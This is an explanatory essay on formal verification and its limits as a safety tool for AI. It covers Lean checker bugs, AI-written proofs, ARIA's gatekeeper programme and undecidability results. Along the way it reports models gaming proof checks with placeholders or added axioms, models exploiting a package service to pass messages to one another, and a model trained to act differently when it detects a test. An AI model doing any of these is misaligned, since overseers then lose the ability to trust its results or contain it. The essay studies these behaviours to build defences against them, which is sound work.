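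None of these checks can show that a translation is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the original text and the formal policy should agree about every decision, but nobody can test this directly because the original text is ambiguous. People can at least review a policy that stays the same for months, as Sankar and colleagues did. Review is much harder with a system like *Sapien* (2026), in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. The model writes the policy before the agent starts work, which makes it harder for an attacker to influence, but the policy would still include any misunderstanding of the user's request.

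## AI-written proofs and verified software

If an AI writes a program and supplies a proof that it meets its specification, engineers can check the whole program before anyone runs it, whereas a shield checks an AI's actions one at a time. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this method, called proof-carrying code, in 1996 so that an operating system could safely run untrusted code in its kernel. The supplier does the hard work of finding a proof, and the recipient only has to run a small checker. The check is just as reliable when the supplier is careless, malicious or an AI.

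Suppose an AI writes a new controller for the nursery heater. It sends the program with a proof by induction that the room never exceeds 23 degrees, and the checker confirms each step. If the program has the original fault and switches the heater off only at exactly 22 degrees, no valid proof exists, so a sound checker will reject every argument the AI tries, however persuasive its explanation.

This also makes proofs useful for training. An AI that is rewarded for passing tests may write a program that passes only those tests. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to game, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in all cases.

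### What people still have to trust

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what people think it means.

| Part | How it could let the nursery overheat |
|---|---|
| Specification | A typing error sets the limit at 32 degrees instead of 23 |
| Axioms | They allow for two degrees of warming in ten minutes, but the real room can warm by three |
| Checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof |
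| Compiler | It mistranslates "22 or above" into the chip's instructions |
| Hardware | The switch sticks with the heater on |

Someone also has to make sure that the installed program is the one the proof covers. Ammann notes that this gets harder when a proof passes between organisations, for example from a company to its regulator.

An AI that searches for anything a proof checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs.

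The disproof was invalid because it exploited two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, did not inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did inspect that part, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug that made it accept the faulty expression there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

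Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error the main checker missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. With help from a researcher at OpenAI, an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker is worth having, but people need to keep it up to date.

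Bugs in the software around the checker can also make a false proof look valid. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a very short bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof relied on a bug in the function that Lean uses to extract pieces of text, not on a fault in the kernel.

### The record before AI

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Klein and colleagues described its verification in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Writing it took about two person-years, but proving that the C code met its specification took about 20, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

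The US defence research agency DARPA then tested software of this kind on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme hired professional attackers, who easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers rebuilt its software with verified components, and the attackers failed to break in, although they had six weeks and the source code. In a later trial on a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, the attackers started with control of the computer partition that ran the camera. They could not disrupt the flight from there because seL4 kept the partitions apart.

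The six weeks of failed attacks are some of the best evidence that verification works outside the laboratory, though they do not prove that no attack could succeed. They also show that engineers do not have to verify everything. The camera partition ran ordinary Linux, and the helicopter was safe from it because the partition was properly isolated.

The obstacle was the effort required. At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

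### What AI can prove about code

AI has made proofs about small programs much easier to produce. The largest benchmark, released in 2025, has more than 12,000 problems. In each, the AI has to write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification. At the time, AI solved only 27 per cent of the problems in Lean.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean problems. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first with five attempts and no reasoning or tools, then with reasoning, a tool for searching existing theorems, and a limited number of calls to the model.

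| Problems | Five attempts, no reasoning | Ten calls | Fifty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on very large numbers (62) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| Memory safety and correctness (172) | 33.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Data structures, algorithms and mathematics (189) | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| All (423) | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

The model is the same in every column, so the improvement came from letting it reason, look things up and use the checker's error messages. On the arithmetic problems, which resemble code used in cryptography, GPT-5.4 solved 12 within ten calls, 20 within twenty and 42 within thirty. Yao suggests the model may have stuck with its first strategy before finding a better one. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents a problem.

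Persistence helped some models less. With fifty calls, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57 per cent of the problems overall but only 18 per cent of the arithmetic ones. Yao also tried having one AI direct several others, each using a different strategy. The first version solved 68 per cent with GPT-5.4, far fewer than the single agent. A later version solved more of the moderately difficult problems at a lower cost, but the single agent remained better on the hardest ones.

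The models could also cheat by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by adding whatever they needed as a new axiom. Yao's system rejected answers that used such tricks. Anyone who accepts proofs from an AI needs a similar check on the axioms those proofs use.

Yao considers the benchmark nearly solved, and GPT-5.4 was only a mid-range model in May 2026. But the problems are small and come with specifications. Yao left out several sets of problems because AI had translated their specifications from informal sources, or because they came partly from code gathered online. The scores therefore show that AI can prove small programs correct once someone has specified what they should do. *VeriSoftBench*, a 2026 benchmark of proofs from whole software projects, is closer to ordinary engineering.

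A larger example is con-leche, a proof checker that has shipped with Lean since October 2026. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof that 0 = 1 unless set theory is inconsistent. Con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

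This removes programming mistakes in the checker from the trusted base, which still includes Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the compiler, where a bug could still spoil the program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug, so a bad proof is unlikely to pass both.

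### What success in mathematics means for software

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

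Earlier that month, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually cannot find the answer with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof, but he cited its Lean certificate and the fact that human experts had gone through it and understood it as reasons to believe it.

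Anthropic's models also proved the Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

A Lean certificate seems to be good evidence that a result is correct. Aaronson noted that nobody had yet retracted an AI result that came with one, while several without one had been wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives figures for 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, and all three retracted papers came without it. That release alone is weak evidence, because if the papers with Lean code had failed at the same rate as the others, there would still have been about a 9 per cent chance of no retractions among them.

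These results leave little doubt that AI can find long and difficult proofs. Proofs about software are often long but seldom need major new mathematical ideas, so finding them is unlikely to remain the main obstacle. Software also has an advantage over mathematics because nobody needs to understand the proof. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, but the owner of a power station only needs to know that the control program is correct.

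Knowing what the AI has proved is the harder part. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since 1859. The seL4 team had to write a specification specially, and it took about 4,900 lines. A typical company's payroll system has no agreed specification, and its requirements change whenever the tax rules do. A program is also useful only when it runs on a machine, so it depends on a compiler and hardware that a theorem doesn't need to stay true. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about how much work proofs take, but very weak evidence about the rest of the trusted base.

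### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a proof that looks like a famous result and isn't. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number *n*, a natural way to write this is that there are primes *p* and *q* with

*p* + *q* = *n*

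Karazoupis instead used a condition that amounts to

(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0

In ordinary arithmetic, the two mean the same. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. If *p* and *q* are both 3, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0, so 3 and 3 count as a pair of primes that add up to 20. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards, which makes the proof trivial. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis tested the pair with exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, it gave the right sum only for 6.

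The same slip could cause damage in software. Suppose a bank's specification requires that the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero. If the specification uses natural numbers, this is true of every withdrawal, including £500 from an account that holds £100. An AI could then prove that a program with no overdraft check meets the requirement. It could do this without intending any harm, because a requirement that is always true is the easiest kind to prove.

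Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a different mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary language, so it is no evidence that the written argument is correct. This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written version, but less to someone who only needs the theorem, because a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem is enough. In software, users usually depend on the statement and never read the argument, so the concern is errors in the statement.

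People can catch many of these errors without reading the proof. Testing the Goldbach statement on the number 20 exposes the fault, and Lahiri similarly checks AI-written specifications against examples of right and wrong answers. Two people can also write the specification independently, since they are unlikely to make the same slip, though they may share a misunderstanding. The post *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports that after an AI proved a conjecture, a reader who had already formalised the same conjecture connected the two versions. A small amount of extra code turned the AI's proof into a proof of the reader's version.

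People have to judge whether each specification is right, and this is now the bottleneck. If AI can produce a thousand verified programs a day, people have a thousand specifications to judge. Ammann wants software that helps by pointing out unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an essay in favour of using formal methods to audit AI, says that nobody has "even remotely" solved the problem of building such tools. One reader replied that better tools would only move the problem, because no proof can establish that a specification describes the right thing. That is true, but moving the problem can still help, because it is much easier to judge whether 3 and 3 should add up to 20 than to find the fault in a formula.

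### Proofs that depend on hard problems

The axioms behind a proof can also fail, and cryptography is the most important example. A secure protocol relies on some calculation being too hard for an attacker. Suppose a public key is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can split 3,233 into 53 × 61, but for a product hundreds of digits long, engineers assume that nobody can find the primes in a reasonable time. A security proof then has the form

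if an attacker can break the protocol, the attacker can also solve the hard problem.

The proof doesn't show that the problem is hard. Nobody has proved this for any problem that could support public-key cryptography. That would require proving that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and that question is still open. VP ≠ VNP is a related result, but it is about formulas such as the permanent and doesn't show that any encryption is hard to break.

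Cryptographers rely instead on experience, treating a problem as hard if experts have tried and failed for decades to solve it. This is closer to testing than to proof, and until recently all the experts were human. AI has already refuted one well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was a conjectured minimum on the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" luck if all of today's cryptographic protocols survived AI mathematicians unscathed.

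On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a program could have a flawless proof and still be vulnerable. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

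Verification is still useful because it rules out ordinary programming errors, which also let attackers in. A good proof also shows engineers which problem it assumes is hard, so they know which systems to change when that problem turns out to be easier than they thought. They then have to verify the replacements, and AI can help with that, but the new standards rest on assumptions of this kind too.

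### ARIA's programme and its gatekeeper

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with a more ambitious aim than secure software. In the original 2024 plan, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. AI would also help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification, search for proofs that the system stayed within a limit on risk, and retrain a powerful model into a neural network that was easier to verify.

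Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, and then to change how countries and companies thought about AI. Dalrymple argued that rivals would have good reason to agree to use AI only inside such systems if the method could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

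ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of this plan in November 2025, when general models seemed likely to make it unnecessary. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple already thought it likely that none of the applicants would win the funding, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds a second reason. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society harder to attack. One part of the programme now develops the mathematical tools, and the other applies them, starting with cybersecurity. An early idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they used to send over private wires. HACMS partly inspired the idea, and Kathleen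 Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple described the plan.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tests each system. This design is sensible because the attackers can find faults in the parts of the trusted base that the proofs don't cover. ARIA has £59 million for the whole programme, which ends in late 2027.

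Ammann lists several open questions, including how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends. The most awkward question is how much the approach depends on AI that is already well behaved. A checker can catch a bad proof from a hostile AI, but not a misleading specification or world model, and ARIA also wants AI to help write those. Ammann is therefore watching whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

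The change of plan was reasonable, but it gave up part of the original purpose. The gatekeeper was supposed to control what a powerful AI does, whereas a verified firewall protects a power grid from attackers, including AI ones. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts about priorities for AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. That category included provable mechanisms to stop an AI from doing particular dangerous things, such as copying data out without permission, so there is still interest in the original aim.

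Verifying a program does not show that the AI that wrote it is safe, because the proof covers only the program. The same AI might write a verified firewall and then help someone break into a hospital, and the proof would not reveal this. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* presents this narrowness as a strength, because the method concerns "the box, not the monster you put in it" and works with any model.

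A verified barrier could contribute to AI safety by containing an AI that nobody trusts, but only if it has the right specification. In July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal service for importing software packages. Even if engineers had proved that this service always delivered the correct package, the models could still have used it to leave messages for one another. To prevent that, engineers would have had to foresee the problem and write a specification that also ruled out communication between the models by any route.

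## What no verifier can decide

Even with the right specification, no verifier can correctly judge every program. Computer scientists have known this since the 1950s. In 2026, several researchers used it to argue that nobody can fully verify advanced AI, though some of their conclusions go beyond what their theorems prove.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose a program *D* could. A programmer could then write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *D* to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. *G* runs forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. When *G* runs on its own text, it stops exactly when *D* predicts that it won't, so *D* is wrong about *G*.

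Now suppose the specification is that a program never wipes the disk. For any program *p* and input *w*, someone can write this program:

1. Run *p* on *w* in a sealed simulation that cannot touch the disk.
2. If *p* stops, wipe the disk.

This program is safe exactly when *p* never stops on *w*. A verifier that could sort every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

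Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property. (If it doesn't, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program *q* lacks it. If we change step 2 to "if *p* stops, do what *q* does", the new program has the property exactly when *p* never stops. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

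The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives an answer and is right about every program. It still allows a sound verifier that gives up on some programs. It therefore limits how useful a verifier can be, but not how far people can trust its approvals.

### Rulebooks for AI-written programs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) describes a hypothetical gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run, using one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. A rulebook covers a program only if there is a certificate that a machine can check in finite time, though finding the certificate may take forever. The result concerns all programs and assumes that the AI can write any computation and that nothing limits a program's time or memory.

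| Rule | Can a rulebook cover exactly the programs that break it? | Can a rulebook cover exactly the programs that keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never wipe the disk | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

As with a runtime monitor, watching a program can prove that the program broke the first rule but never that it will always follow that rule. Leaks of a secret are harder to detect this way, because a program that prints 0 for one value of the secret and has printed nothing yet for the other may be leaking or just slow.

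Pérez-Acle also showed how to construct a safe program that can't be certified under a given rulebook. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and wipes the disk if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program never wipes the disk and is safe. The program consists of the rulebook's own checking program plus a nearly fixed amount of extra code, 938 to 949 characters in four trials.

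Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent of which were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps was enough to expose every program known to be unsafe. An AI could try to defeat the gatekeeper by deliberately writing programs whose safety is hard to decide, but a sound gatekeeper would refuse them.

A program can be hard to judge without referring to itself. Another of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks each even number from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote.

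### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) covers both fixed systems and systems that change themselves. This work is also about all programs. For fixed systems, it combines Rice's theorem with older results by Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, so checking finite machines one by one will not give a guarantee about all of them. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can, in principle, settle the question for any single finite machine by exhaustive search.

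For systems that change, Gumbau Mezquita considered a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The successor's behaviour must depend only on what the old program does, not on how its code is written. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and if a program that does nothing is unsafe, the rule must leave it unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

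Gumbau Mezquita concluded that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe. This does not follow from the paper's own example, in which a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces its successor by deleting every answer except the one for input 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe therefore knows that its successor won't be. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it was safe before the change.

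A corrected version of the claim holds for some rules. Suppose a harmless program prints the text of another program and then replaces itself with that program. Knowing that the first program is harmless doesn't help a verifier decide whether the second is, because the second could be any program, and Rice's theorem applies to it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches the related result that no universal procedure can certify whether a proposed modification improves an agent.

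Gumbau Mezquita also argued that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. A proof checker need not modify itself and can be far simpler than the programs whose proofs it checks. It can reject programs that arrive without proofs, although it has no way to evaluate them.

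### Complicated cases

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) considers single instances, each consisting of an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity of an instance, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A list of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

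Hasan assumed a sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list, and a policy that a fixed share of all possible instances satisfy, so that some of those instances are very complex. The theorem is that, once *n* is large enough, the theory proves no statement of the form

"*x* satisfies the policy, and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

Suppose the theory could prove, for *n* = 1,000,000, that a particular string *x* has no description of *n* bits or fewer. A short program could search the theory's proofs until it found one of this form, then print *x*. The program would need a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen bits to store *n*. So *x* would have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof.

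From this, Hasan concluded that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance above a given complexity. But the theorem only rules out proving together that an instance is compliant and that its complexity is above that level. Suppose a nursery's log contains a million temperature readings, each randomly 20 or 21 degrees. The log is extremely complex, but a verifier can easily prove that it stays within a 23-degree limit by checking each reading. Certifying compliance doesn't require proving that the log is complex, which the verifier can't do.

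Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. That is a good idea, but the theorem gives no special reason for it. Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof that a checker accepts, so if the stronger conclusion were true, it would apply to these proofs too.

### Evidence from behaviour

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) examines what testers can learn about a system's norms by watching its behaviour. It assumes that the testers see only finitely many interactions, that the system may respond to clues that it is being tested, and that two possible sets of norms lead to the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tests cannot show which set the system follows.

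In one example, a simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts the agent encounters later. An agent that crosses carefully when it sees guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut, passes every test. More tests with guardrails would not reveal this flaw, though a single layout without them might.

The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the important question is whether real models behave this way. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that followed the rules when its prompt made the test explicit and behaved differently when the clue was less direct. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not universal.

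The same paper also has a more encouraging result. If *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's observations give it about whether it is in a test, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

√(2*I*).

If the observations contain no more than 0.005 bits of information, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore learn more by making tests look like ordinary use, although that is hard with a system that is good at telling tests from ordinary use. Evidence from inside the system could also help, because the theorem covers only behaviour.

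### Programs built to be verified

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody could guarantee a superintelligent AI's safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, mainly argues that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. CSER made a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers can also write code to be easy to verify.

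Some widely used systems already depend on this. Pérez-Acle points to eBPF, which lets people add small programs to an operating system's kernel but accepts only those its verifier can prove safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for every step of computation, so no program can run forever. A gatekeeper of this kind needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must reject. The list can leave out other safe programs without making the system less safe.

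This approach is less flexible because it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried a very simple rule that admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. In one experiment, the rule admitted 72 per cent of the safe three-state models but only 47 per cent of the safe five-state models.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, and CSER replied that engineers could build one that didn't. This reply is weaker for systems produced by training, because nobody wrote the weights with a proof in mind. One pass through a neural network does a fixed number of calculations, so a verifier could in principle check every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, not the halting problem. But an AI agent with growing memory and the ability to write and run code can carry out almost any computation, and developers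 now sell agents largely for their ability to write and run new programs. For these agents, engineers can apply CSER's reply to the sandbox, the shield and the rules for accepting code, but not to the network itself.

A system that rewrites itself can meet the same standard if its designers restrict the changes. Suppose a nursery controller may replace its own program only if a separate checker, which the controller cannot alter, accepts a proof that the new version keeps the room at or below 23 degrees. Every version is then safe in the model, but some better controllers will never run because nobody finds a proof for them. If the system must also be able to replace the checker with a more powerful one, it faces the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

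*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives another reason to prefer proofs here. It considers a gate that classifies each proposed change as safe or dangerous, with occasional errors. If the gate keeps letting through one dangerous change in a thousand, some will almost certainly get in after enough proposals. Under the paper's main assumptions about how quickly the risk has to fall, a gate that becomes strict enough over time to prevent this also ends up rejecting nearly all the good changes. A sound verifier avoids this dilemma because it can keep accepting changes without accumulating risk, but nobody has one for a large neural network.

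### Does every true safety property have a proof?

In the 2024 discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro defended formal methods by citing Gödel's completeness theorem, which he said implies that "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds".

The theorem, from 1929, concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. If a statement is true in every model of the axioms, it can be proved from them. Omohundro stated this correctly elsewhere in the discussion. But a safety property that "actually holds" is true in the case people care about and may be false in other models of the same axioms.

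A program can be safe even if its safety can't be proved in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Suppose a program lists everything that follows from ZFC and wipes the disk if it ever finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the program is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program is safe. Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gives a concrete example, a simple computer with 7,910 internal states. If a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent, ZFC can prove neither that this machine runs forever nor that it stops. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports a later claim of the same result with 748 states.

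This does not contradict the completeness theorem, because if ZFC is consistent, some of its models contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains that a machine can stop in such a model after one of these nonstandard numbers of steps. The real machine still never stops, but "it never stops" is then not true in every model, so the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a proof.

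Omohundro's inference therefore needs axioms strong enough to exclude every model in which the property fails. For the program above, adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" is enough. Omohundro noted that cryptographers do something similar when they assume that a problem is hard. No consistent list of axioms that a computer can generate is enough for every program, because someone can always write a program that searches for a contradiction in that list. Separately, the axioms must describe the physical world correctly.

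For a digital machine with a fixed amount of memory, Omohundro's conclusion is right for a simpler reason, which is that a complete list of the states the machine can reach is itself a proof, though an enormous one. His practical advice doesn't depend on Gödel either. He argued that a programmer who has a good informal reason to trust some code should be able to turn it into a formal proof, usually four to ten times as long. He also argued that people without such a reason shouldn't deploy the code where it could hurt someone.

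### Impossible or too expensive

For any question about a finite machine, some program could compute the answer, but the computation may take far too long. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Yet a hardware engineer in the 2024 discussion cited a team that proved such a circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing. The team split the problem into parts, which worked because they could base the proof on the structure of division.

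Suppose an electronic lock takes a 128-bit code, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and opens if the result equals a number that the factory chose at random. An engineer could find out whether any code opens the lock by trying them all, and there are exactly as many codes as there were pairs of inputs for the divider. But cryptographers design the scrambling function to have no structure that allows a shortcut. Unless someone finds a weakness in it, an engineer who tries codes on an ordinary computer for a century without success will still not know whether any code works.

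Pérez-Acle proved that some programs always take this much computation to judge. If every program has a limit of *T* steps, one program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong if it finishes early enough for the program to act on the prediction. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly as long on that program as running it for all *T* steps. For programs with *m* bits of memory, the corresponding limit is about 2ᵐ steps. With only 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

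Omohundro proposed designing systems whose safety doesn't depend on such cases. A nursery controller might search for the cheapest heating schedule, and nobody may be able to predict how long the search will take. The engineer can give it one second and switch the heater off if it hasn't produced a schedule by then. If a simple rule also checks every schedule the search produces, the engineer can prove without analyzing the search that the room stays at or below 23 degrees.
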